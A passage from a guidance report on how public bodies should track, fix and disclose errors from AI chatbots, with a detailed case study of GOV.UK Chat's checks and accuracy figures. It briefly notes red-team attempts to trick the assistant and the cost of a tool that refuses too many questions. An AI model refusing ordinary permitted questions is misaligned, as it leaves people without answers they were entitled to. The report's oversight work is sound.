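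Something like the third row probably happened in Belgium. In the pilot, 2.7% of answers got a thumbs-down. After the hospital-wide launch, about 20,000 messages drew 100 thumbs-down, or 0.5%. Griot and colleagues attribute the drop in feedback to the enthusiasm of the pilot's volunteers, but a manager who watched only the thumbs-down rate might have concluded that the assistant had become five times better. Griot and colleagues recommend sampling conversations instead of relying on ratings.

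Similar reports are still a good reason for a targeted check. Reviewers can also search for follow-up messages such as "that's wrong" to find errors that nobody reported. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in developers' messages and found one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. This method finds only errors that users notice, and it involves reading messages they did not send as feedback, so the privacy notice should mention it.

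### Following a report to its end

Suppose a resident reports that a council's chatbot gave her 28 days to appeal against a decision, when the limit is 14.

1. **Acknowledge the report.** The council gives her a reference number and a date for its reply. It also tells her the real deadline straight away, since she may have only a few days left.
2. **Grade the severity.** A wrong appeal deadline is serious because it could cost someone a legal right. The policy lead withdraws the topic that day, before anyone knows the cause.
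3. **Reproduce the error.** A reviewer puts the same question to the same version 20 times, and 7 answers give 28 days. If all 20 had been right, the saved output would still prove that the error happened, so the report would stay open.
4. **Find the cause.** The reviewer looks at the passages the tool retrieved and finds an old web page with the former time limit.
5. **Fix it.** The council deletes the page. Merely instructing the chatbot to answer "14 days" would leave the page's other outdated rules in use.
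6. **Retest.** The reviewer asks the question again in several wordings and reruns the council's fixed test set. Twenty correct answers in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, so the reviewer asks 60 times, which brings the limit down to about 5%. The question then joins the test set for good.
7. **Correct the records.** A search of the log finds 140 answers about this deadline since the limit changed, 45 of them wrong. Some of the wrong dates are now in call notes, which staff correct with a dated explanation.
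8. **Tell those affected.** The council writes to the people it can identify, puts a notice on the chatbot for the rest, and accepts late appeals from anyone it misled.
9. **Answer the person who reported it.** She learns what went wrong and what has changed. If the council had found the answer correct, it would explain why.

Step 4 can lead to five kinds of cause, which need different fixes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Usual fix |
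|---|---|---|
| Source content | The tool quoted the page correctly, but the page is wrong | Correct or delete the page |
| Retrieval | The right page exists, but the tool didn't fetch it | Repair the index or the search settings |
| Instructions | The error disappears when staff change the tool's instructions | Rewrite them and retest |
| Model | The right passage was there, and the answer contradicts it whatever the instructions | Change the model, block the topic or go to the vendor |
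| User | The request left out a fact that changes the answer, such as living in Scotland | Make the tool ask for it |

In the Belgian pilot, one physician reported that a summary left out pathology results. The hospital's data system had not indexed the results correctly, so a better model would not have helped. Teams should attribute an error to the user only after ruling out other causes, because blaming the user requires no work from the team.

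Serious reports need someone to read them the same day, while minor ones can wait for a monthly meeting. The Belgian team sorted reports as they came in and reviewed them all once a month. In the German study, nobody monitored conversations as they happened, and the automated check ran only once, after 129 days. The analysis found that one user had expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis and that the chatbot had offered no crisis contacts. The operators then immediately revised its crisis instructions, but this could have been months too late to help that user.

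Lange and colleagues then retested the conversation, and the chatbot responded as intended. They claim only that this one failure is fixed. People, not automated graders, should do such retests, at least for serious errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that when user feedback led a model to fix a fault, automated graders often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one.

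After an AI tool is corrected, its earlier errors remain in the files. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from clinics in Kenya in 2024. The AI made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. A council that has shared a faulty record with a hospital or school should also send them the correction.

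Step 8 is difficult if the service is anonymous. The German operators could not contact the suicidal user because they had no names. They later reconsidered the design but kept it, reasoning that anonymity makes people more willing to share things they are ashamed of. That is a defensible choice for a health charity. A council could let users leave a phone number if they want to hear about corrections.

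### Rules for suspending a tool

Without a written rule, the decision to switch a tool off falls to people who are under pressure to keep it running. The Australian Attorney-General's Department says it "may" restrict, correct or pause AI use while it investigates a report, according to a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics. That wording leaves the decision until an incident occurs. West Midlands Police paused Copilot only after the false match had become a national scandal, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*.

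A council could adopt rules like these before launch:

| Trigger | Action | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed error that could cost someone their safety, home or legal rights | Withdraw the topic the same day | The fix passes its retest |
| The same serious error returns after a fix | Suspend the tool for that use | Someone outside the team confirms the cause |
| The whole 95% interval for the error rate is above the agreed limit | Suspend the tool for that use | A new random sample meets the limit |
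| An output reveals one person's data to another | Stop the whole tool at once | The data protection officer agrees |
| The log stops saving requests or outputs | Stop the tool within one working day | Staff can retrieve a test entry |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Run the test set the same day, and stop the tool if it makes a serious error | The tool passes the test set |

The third rule suspends the tool only when the whole interval is above the limit. With a limit of 5%, finding 60 errors in 600 answers would trigger a suspension, because the interval runs from 7.8% to 12.7%. Finding 36 errors would not, because the interval of 4.4% to 8.2% includes the limit, and the council would check more answers instead. For high-stakes uses, the tool should instead run only while the whole interval is below the limit.

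None of the triggers is based on the number of reports. Three similar reports in a week should start an investigation, but a month with few or no reports should never be a reason to switch a tool back on.

Staff also need a way to work without the tool. If a team has forgotten how to write its own case notes, or has lost the staff positions needed to write them, its manager will find reasons not to suspend the tool.

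### Records an auditor would need

An auditor should be able to pick any closed report and follow it from the first message to the final reply. For each report, the council should keep:

- the saved request, output, retrieved passages and version numbers
- the dates of each step and the name of the person who took it
- the severity grade, with reasons for any later change
- the cause, the fix and the retest results
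- a list of the records corrected and the people told
- all correspondence with the vendor.

The institution should also keep its monthly totals of outputs and reports, its sampling results, and a record of every decision to suspend a tool or to keep using it when a rule required suspension. Staff should label documents they wrote with AI, because otherwise nobody can find the other files that a fault may have affected.

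The auditor can then trace 20 closed reports to check whether the council did what it recorded. The auditor can also take 20 errors that reviewers found by sampling and count how many were ever added to the list.

### How reporting channels fail

Some channels fail because nobody is responsible for them. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) looked for AI errors in the safety reporting system for veterans' hospitals, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no mention of AI in the system, although staff were using two chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. The reporting form had no category for AI, and hospitals could not identify records written with it. The department's patient safety centre had asked for a category in 2025 but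 had not received a decision. The two teams that ran the AI tools had not involved the centre in the launch.

In an early warning in January 2026, the inspector general noted that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). By June, the service was planning an AI category and a campaign to encourage staff to report, and had given the patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee. Australia has a general requirement for federal agencies to have a process for AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns, according to DTA (2026), the government's digital agency.

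Institutions can also collect reports without acting on them. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they did capture, and that even fewer led to improvements. Because M-25-21 sets no deadline for acting on feedback, each US agency has to set its own. A simple test is to submit a harmless report and time the reply.

Fear of blame is harder to fix. The police watchdog for England and Wales is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member over the Maccabi ban. IOPC (2026) alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. In August the watchdog had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. Staff can reasonably be expected to correct errors they know about, but colleagues who follow the case may conclude that it is dangerous to have used AI at all, and keep quiet.

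An employer can reduce that danger by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for an AI error that they report promptly, while treating concealment as misconduct. Guidance cited by VA OIG recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting, which presumably means hiding the reporter's identity. Anonymity protects staff, but an anonymous report about a home visit may be impossible to investigate. Confidential reporting to someone outside their line of management is probably a better default.

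Vendors may also fail to act. A public body can ask in its contract for more than the general inbox that M-26-04 accepts, such as a named contact, a deadline for each level of severity and the right to withhold payment while a serious fault remains. It should send the vendor a redacted example that reproduces the fault, since Microsoft could do little with an error it couldn't replicate. Until the vendor fixes the fault, the body can itself block the affected topic. It can also ask other customers whether they have seen the fault, because a vendor will find it harder to dismiss a report from five councils as an isolated case.

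## Telling users what a tool cannot do

Some faults stay in a tool for weeks after someone reports them, and others have no known fix. A limitation notice can help people avoid harm from these faults, but staff, members of the public and readers of finished documents need different information at different times.

| Audience | What they need to know | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the tool | Its usual errors, and the tasks they must not give it | When they open a draft to approve it | "Summaries often leave out risks. List the risks in the file before you read this one." |
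| Members of the public who ask it questions | What it covers, how to check an answer and where else to ask | Before the first question, and beside any answer they might act on | "These rules apply in England only." |
| Readers of a document made with it | Which parts it wrote, who checked them and against what | On the document and every copy of it | "An AI tool drafted this note. Ana Reid, who was at the meeting, checked it on 4 March." |

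A warning about omissions belongs on the approval screen because staff may have forgotten their training by the time they approve an output. Members of the public have usually had no training and may use the tool only once.

### What people want from a notice

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its output, about 75% said they do at least sometimes.

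Respondents also marked sample notices with a positive and a negative highlighter. About 1.5 people liked the phrase "AI can make mistakes" for every person who disliked it. For "Verify the results", the ratio was 4 to 1. People also responded well to invitations to give feedback. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings, to give specific instructions for checking results, and to remind users that they can report problems. They also suggest that developers describe how they make the product safe and how the product is improving.

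The advice about checking and reporting is sensible, but the advice to reassure people is less convincing. Reading that a tool is "constantly improving" does not help a claimant spot a wrong figure, and may make them less likely to look for one. Three of the five authors work at Google, which has a commercial interest in people trusting generative AI, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute.

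The survey measured what people like and what they say they do, but did not test whether any wording helps them find errors. Respondents may also overstate how much they check. About 13% of those who answered the open question wrote that they always check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14 of 1,000 US AI users surveyed (1.4%) said so. The two surveys asked the question differently, which may explain some of the gap.

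Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues check an answer only when it looks suspicious, so they miss plausible errors. Others wanted to know how to check quickly, how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles best. A council that checks a sample of its chatbot's answers on each topic can tell users how often it is wrong on each.

### What notices change

A good notice makes people less likely to follow wrong answers without putting them off right ones. Two randomised experiments measured both effects.

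*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 people on hard logic questions from a US law school admission test. Participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice, which was wrong about half the time. Some saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information", and others saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink.

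In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, along with an AI's answers. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three relevant web pages.

| What the researchers added | Followed wrong answers | Followed right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
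| Highlighting of uncertain words (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Explanation, no links (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Links, no explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Links added to an explained answer (Kim and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 78% → 80% |

The percentages from Bo and colleagues cover only people whose first answer differed from the model's, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

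The disclaimer did surprisingly well on the logic questions, but it brought no clear improvement when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person also saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such studies and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't.

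Highlighting stopped more people from following wrong advice. It also seems to have put some people off right advice, although that effect could be due to chance. The trade-off looks worse for a tool that is usually right. Suppose a benefits tool is wrong one time in ten and highlighting has the same effects as in the experiment. For every 100 answers that contradict what people first thought, highlighting would stop them from following about 2 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

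Links led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but most people still followed the wrong ones. They opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the links may have helped mainly by looking credible. That could explain why people followed more right answers, but credibility alone should have made them follow more wrong answers too. They probably followed fewer because some people opened a page and saw that it contradicted the AI, which 45 participants described doing.

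A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing if the user doesn't open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations raised trust even when they were random, and that trust was lower when people checked them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users clicked on about 12% of references, and that click rates were no higher on other systems.

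Showing the relevant passage beside the answer would save people from having to click through to it. In one experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated false claims about data as less accurate when a citation opened a small window showing the steps behind the claim. The passage has to include any conditions attached to the rule, because a source that only seems to support a wrong answer can mislead people. Chanda and colleagues found that this happens even to physicians.

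Confidence scores are riskier because they can make wrong answers seem more accurate. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer each, in most cases with a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". A high-confidence sign raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, whether or not the answer was right. Participants rated right answers as more accurate than wrong ones by about the same amount. The study measured perceptions, not behaviour. The researchers also assigned the signs regardless of accuracy, so a score that tracked accuracy could still help a little.

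People disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Hedged wording has similar problems. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people hear a plain statement as a confident one, which is a reason to have tools express doubt. However, in *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 medical chatbot conversations. Participants generally found the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. The study was small, relied on stated intentions and didn't randomise the scenarios, so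 it is weak evidence either way.

More specific warnings seem to work better, but not reliably. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three domains. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. The label "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they remained just as sure that they had been right.

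A warning about a tool's limits is more likely to work if people can act on it. A claimant who is warned that a benefits tool may be wrong can look up the payment rate. A warning that a chatbot flatters its users is less likely to help, because they can't look up whether they were right in a quarrel.

### Labels on documents

In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw an AI label before chatting remembered it. Among people who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one. But 98% of that group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label added almost nothing to what people already knew.

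Readers of a case note usually can't tell how it was written, so a label gives them new information. "Produced with AI" is still too vague, because it casts the same doubt on every sentence. "Reviewed by a human" may be worse, since it could describe a two-minute skim. A useful label identifies the source, the checker and anything left unconfirmed:

> An AI tool drafted this note from a recording of the visit on 3 March. Ana Reid, who made the visit, checked it against the recording on 4 March. She could not confirm the dose of the heart medicine.

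With the label, the next social worker knows to ask about the dose. Staff should store the label with the text, not just on a cover page, because people copy paragraphs from one file to another. Internal records should keep the label despite the EU AI Act's exemption for reviewed text, because a later reader may need to know who did the review.

If staff used AI only to correct the spelling of a letter, a label would not give the reader any useful information. If every letter has a label, people will probably stop reading the labels.

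### GOV.UK Chat's opening messages

Official branding can undermine warnings about a tool's errors. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in early tests of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

The app now introduces the assistant with three messages, one per screen, which the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes:

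1. what GOV.UK Chat is for and what it covers
2. a reminder that AI can make mistakes, with encouragement to check answers against the sources provided
3. how the service uses data from conversations, as part of asking for consent.

Every GOV.UK Chat answer also links to the guidance it is based on. A standing page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that AI tools can hallucinate and that this one uses only GOV.UK guidance.

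This is a decent design. The second message pairs a general warning with a specific action, which is roughly what respondents in the US survey preferred, and the links let users take that action. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that people in early tests followed the links when they wanted reassurance.

However, users see the same warning whether they ask about passport photos or a tax penalty, and they see it before they have an answer to check. The team reports that users appreciated the links but doesn't report how many opened them. That figure would be easy to collect, and the experiments suggest it may be low.

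### Rewriting a vague notice

Suppose a council's housing benefit assistant carries the notice "AI can make mistakes." The council's samples and error reports show two common serious faults. The assistant ignores income that the person didn't mention, and it sometimes quotes last year's rates. A better notice would be:

> This assistant explains the general rules on Housing Benefit. It cannot access your claim. It sometimes leaves out income or savings that count, and sometimes gives last year's rates. Before you act on an answer, check the list of income that counts and the year of the rates on the page linked below it. To ask about your own claim or an appeal deadline, call the number on your decision letter. If an answer looks wrong, press "Report a problem". This will not affect your claim.

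The notice's last sentence is there because people who depend on a benefit may be afraid to complain to the office that pays it. The notice doesn't use the researchers' term "hallucination" because the word wouldn't tell a claimant what to look for.

Few people will read all of this before asking a question, so the council should divide it up. The first paragraph and the phone number can go on the opening screen. The warning about income and rates should appear only beside answers that involve them, and the report button should appear under every answer. A claimant who asks about office hours then sees no warning about income, so she is more likely to read one when it matters.

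Someone has to keep the notice current. Once the council removes the old rates from the assistant's sources and a new sample confirms the fix, the warning about those rates should be removed. If sampling finds a new fault, the person responsible for the topic should add it to the notice the same day.

The council can also test whether the notice works. It could give half of a group of volunteers the old notice and the other half the new one, show them all a mix of right and wrong answers, and ask what they would do next. If 60% of people would act on a wrong answer under the old notice and 45% under the new one, a test with 200 people in each group would have about an 85% chance of detecting the difference. The council should also count how many people reject right answers.

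### When a refusal or a partial answer works better

In May 2026, LITRG, a UK group that explains tax to people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right only if the person's total taxable income is no more than £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking this, but someone who read only the first line could miss it.

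A warning that AI makes mistakes helps little here, because the first line doesn't look like a mistake. The tool could instead ask, "Do you have any other taxable income?" Or it could put the condition first: "You can keep the payment if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* reports that the team has already taught GOV.UK Chat to ask clarifying questions when a question is ambiguous. Questions like this one are harder because they seem complete but leave out a fact that matters.

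A partial answer is useful if the tool has the rule but not the person's circumstances. It can list the income that counts and leave the calculation to an adviser. But it must make clear what is missing, because a user may not notice the gap. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* reports that answers marked inaccurate often dealt with only part of the question.

A refusal is better if a wrong answer could do serious harm and the person has no good way to check it. Suppose 1,000 people ask about an appeal deadline and 50 get a wrong date. If they behaved like the participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, about 41 of the 50 would follow the wrong date without source links and 38 would with them, so the links would save three people. A refusal that sends everyone to a page staff have approved would protect all 50 from the chatbot's mistake, but the other 950 would have to spend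 a minute or two reading the page.

Refusing too many questions also does harm, because someone who gets no answer may give up on a benefit or ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. Each refusal should include a link to the right page or a phone number that someone answers. The council should also report the tool's refusal rate beside its error rate, because a tool that refused every question would have an error rate of zero.

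### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

LITRG reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for complying with the tax rules, and advises them to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. This is good advice for them, because a wrong answer doesn't generally change the tax they owe. But the public body may still have some responsibility for the answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues also point to courts that have penalised lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures to verify rather than excusable tool errors. The Canadian decision concerned a private company and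 doesn't bind public bodies in other countries, but it gives councils reason to doubt that linking to the right page would serve as a defence.

Leaving responsibility with the public body also makes practical sense, because it chose the tool, holds the logs and can correct the source page or switch off a topic. The person asking can do none of this. If the notice made her responsible for errors, the council would have less reason to fix them.

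A notice can set out what the council will do when the tool is wrong: "If you missed a deadline because of an answer from this assistant, tell us and we will consider your appeal as if it had arrived on time." The council would have to confirm that the law allows this. It should also let people save a dated copy of each answer to use as evidence in an appeal.

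## A worked case: overseeing the GOV.UK Chat assistant

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services in about 11 seconds, too little time for an official to read the answer. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the tool's official transparency record from October 2025, has a heading for human review, but the only reviewer it mentions is the user, who sees which pages an answer came from and is encouraged to check them. Kim and colleagues found that people seldom open such links, so this is a weak safeguard on its own. Officials have to check before launch or after the answer has gone out.

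### How the assistant produces an answer

The transparency record and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe the following steps:

1. Software goes through more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK and removes those likely to contain personal data. It splits the remaining 100,000 or so at their headings, which gives about 700,000 passages. When a department updates a page, the collection updates too.
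2. When a question arrives, the software rejects it if it contains something like an email address or a card number.
3. A language model sorts the question by type. It blocks inappropriate requests, asks for more detail if the question is ambiguous, and passes genuine questions on.
4. A search finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and ranks current, authoritative pages higher.
5. The model writes an answer from those passages alone and cites them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
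6. A model checks the draft's tone and quality and looks for anything that amounts to personal advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

Step 6 is the only check that every answer goes through before the user sees it. Neither source describes it as comparing each fact with the passages, so a polite, fluent answer that leaves out a condition would probably pass.

Several groups can change what the assistant tells people. Departments can correct the source pages, and the Government Digital Service can change the instructions, the search and the filters. The AI company Anthropic supplies the language model, but the version in the transparency record was a dated release of Claude Sonnet 4, which protects the service against an unannounced switch to another model. According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the model runs in accounts that the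 government controls, and Anthropic cannot see the conversations.

### The six criteria

The team judges the assistant on six criteria. The failures in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It adds a rule that is in none of the passages |
| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and the tool handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains passport renewal to someone who has lost a passport |
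| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives last year's rate |
| Factual completeness | It includes all necessary details | It describes a benefit but not the income limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives one person 14 days and the next 28 |
| Reputational safety | The tool limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | It recommends a political party |

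Each new version has to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. This is a good rule because the criteria can conflict. For example, the team could raise the answer rate by letting the model answer from passages that barely fit the question, but accuracy would probably fall.

### Three layers of checking

The team first runs automated tests. It uses one set of questions with ideal answers and another to check whether the model sorts questions correctly. An automated grader scores each answer on how many of its facts are right, how many of the necessary facts it includes, and whether it is relevant and grounded. The tests let the team compare two versions quickly, but they cover only the questions in the sets. The sets are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

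Content designers and subject specialists from several departments then read logs of real conversations, compare the answers with the team's quality standards, and look for the causes of failures. They need to see whole conversations because the assistant uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users that clearing old messages before changing the subject makes answers more accurate, so a reviewer who tested every question in a fresh chat could miss some errors.

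The government's AI Security Institute also tried to provoke harmful answers. During the pilots, the team counted 508 attempts by users to trick the assistant into an inappropriate answer, and it reports that the safeguards stopped them all. This is encouraging, but the count would not include any successful attempt that nobody noticed.

The third layer is live monitoring, in which software tracks real conversations and flags possible problems for a person to review. The Government Digital Service promises that this happens "in a timely manner" but gives no deadline, no list of triggers and no count of flagged answers. The software could easily miss a plausible tax answer that omits a condition, so the team also needs people to read a random sample of live answers.

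GOV.UK Chat keeps conversations for 12 months and links them to a code for each user, so the team could in principle find everyone who received a particular wrong answer and show them a correction in the app. The operators of the German Parkinson's chatbot could not do this. However, GOV.UK Chat's privacy notice does not list sending corrections among the reasons for keeping the data.

The team also says it cannot make ad hoc fixes for particular questions, because every improvement has to work across the whole of GOV.UK. This is a sensible rule for improving the product, since hundreds of special instructions would soon contradict one another. But it should not stop the team from blocking a topic the same day it learns of a serious error.

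### What the pilots measured

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* gives the figures for two public pilots:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Reviewed, as a share of questions asked | 4.5% | 50% |

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half. The assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

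The team attributes the improvement to its own data scientists and better models, but the published figures do not separate their effects. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* describes a trial for business users, probably the website pilot, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app version ran on Claude. The questions may also have changed, since business owners who arrive from a page about trade marks ask different questions from people using a general app. Unless the team scored both versions on the same questions, easier questions could account for some of the improvement.

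### What "90% accurate" means

Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that omits one of five conditions is inaccurate even if the other four are right. According to the team, many inaccurate answers are partial, and these may still be useful.

At 90% accuracy, 1,000 of every 10,000 answers would be inaccurate. The calculation is slightly different for every 10,000 in-scope *questions*, because the assistant leaves 12% of them unanswered:

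$$10{,}000 \times 0.88 \times 0.10 = 880$$

So 880 people would get an inaccurate answer, 1,200 would get none, and 7,920 would get an accurate one. This assumes that the 90% covers only questions the assistant answered, which seems the natural reading. Users of the app pilot asked about four questions each, and someone who gets four answers has a 34% chance of at least one inaccurate answer if errors are independent.

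The 90% accuracy figure comes from expert judgement and automated scoring, in proportions the team has not given. Scoring errors could matter more than sampling error, which is about 1.6 percentage points either way for a random sample of 1,338. If the scoring missed half of the inaccurate answers and marked no accurate ones as inaccurate, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 20%. The team could show how reliable the scoring is by publishing how often its automated grader agreed with the experts and how many inaccurate answers it missed.

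The figure also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an opinion paper from a consultancy, points out that the failures could be concentrated in trivial questions or in questions about someone's tax, visa or benefits. Of the 1,000 inaccurate answers, 20 might cause someone to lose money or a legal right, or 300 might. Accuracy would be 90% in both cases, but running the service without review would be reasonable only in the first.

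A breakdown by topic would help too. If 30% of answers concerned tax and 80% of those were accurate, overall accuracy would still be 90% as long as about 94% of the other answers were accurate.

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network. That might be true, since helpline staff also make mistakes, but the team's reports on the pilots and the launch give no error rate for staff. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the assistant and to staff. Staff can also look up a caller's records or ask a colleague.

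### Results since the launch

The assistant became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* describes this as accuracy matching the 90% benchmark. At that accuracy, if the assistant answered 88% of the 15,000 questions, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate. The real number is probably lower, because some questions must have been out of scope.

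The launch announcement does not give the number of live answers that people checked or the method they used to choose them. The audience could also grow quickly. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at the time, though they have to opt in to the assistant. In June 2026, a month after the launch, the transparency record still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, so anyone using it to judge the oversight of the live service would have been reading about a much smaller one.

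The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the assistant on common tax questions that May. One comprehensive answer addressed whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. The assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other circumstances could still require a return.

The assistant also gave a badly wrong answer when LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said no, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the house is a second home that cost £150,000 and is now worth £250,000, the owner could owe tax on a £100,000 gain despite receiving no money.

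LITRG concluded that the assistant's accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. It also chose the questions itself rather than sampling them. In an article for tax advisers that July, LITRG still thought the assistant could help people find the right guidance, though with possibly limited accuracy.

The tax expert Dan Neidle raised similar concerns in *The Times*, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). In an exchange that Public Sector Network describes, someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The assistant answered that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, eligibility ends when adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. The assistant's conclusion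 could be right, because with no other income this person would have exactly £100,000 and stay eligible. But they would not learn from the answer that another pound of income would make them ineligible. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have passed the answer despite this omission.

The capital gains, childcare and winter fuel answers each left out a condition, and two of the omissions could have cost someone a lot of money. These answers resemble the partial answers that the team mentions when explaining the assistant's inaccuracies, so a partial answer can be a serious failure. In the early experiment, the Government Digital Service found that hallucinations mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, but these three answers followed ordinary questions in plain English. Reviewers should record what an incomplete answer left out and whether the missing part would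 have changed what the person did.

### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

The Open Data Institute's benchmark shows how general-purpose models handle the same subject as GOV.UK Chat, though it did not test GOV.UK Chat itself. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and answers from them. The questions imitate the style of Reddit posts and come from invented people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs, and the final set has 22,066 pairs.

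To score a chatbot's answer, software splits it into separate claims, and a grader checks each claim against the facts in the reference answer. Suppose the reference contains four facts and the chatbot makes six claims, three of them supported. Half of its claims are supported (precision), and they amount to three-quarters of the four facts (recall). The score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.6$$

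When given no example answers, the 11 models had average scores between 0.75 and 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. A gap that large would arise if, for instance, 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero.

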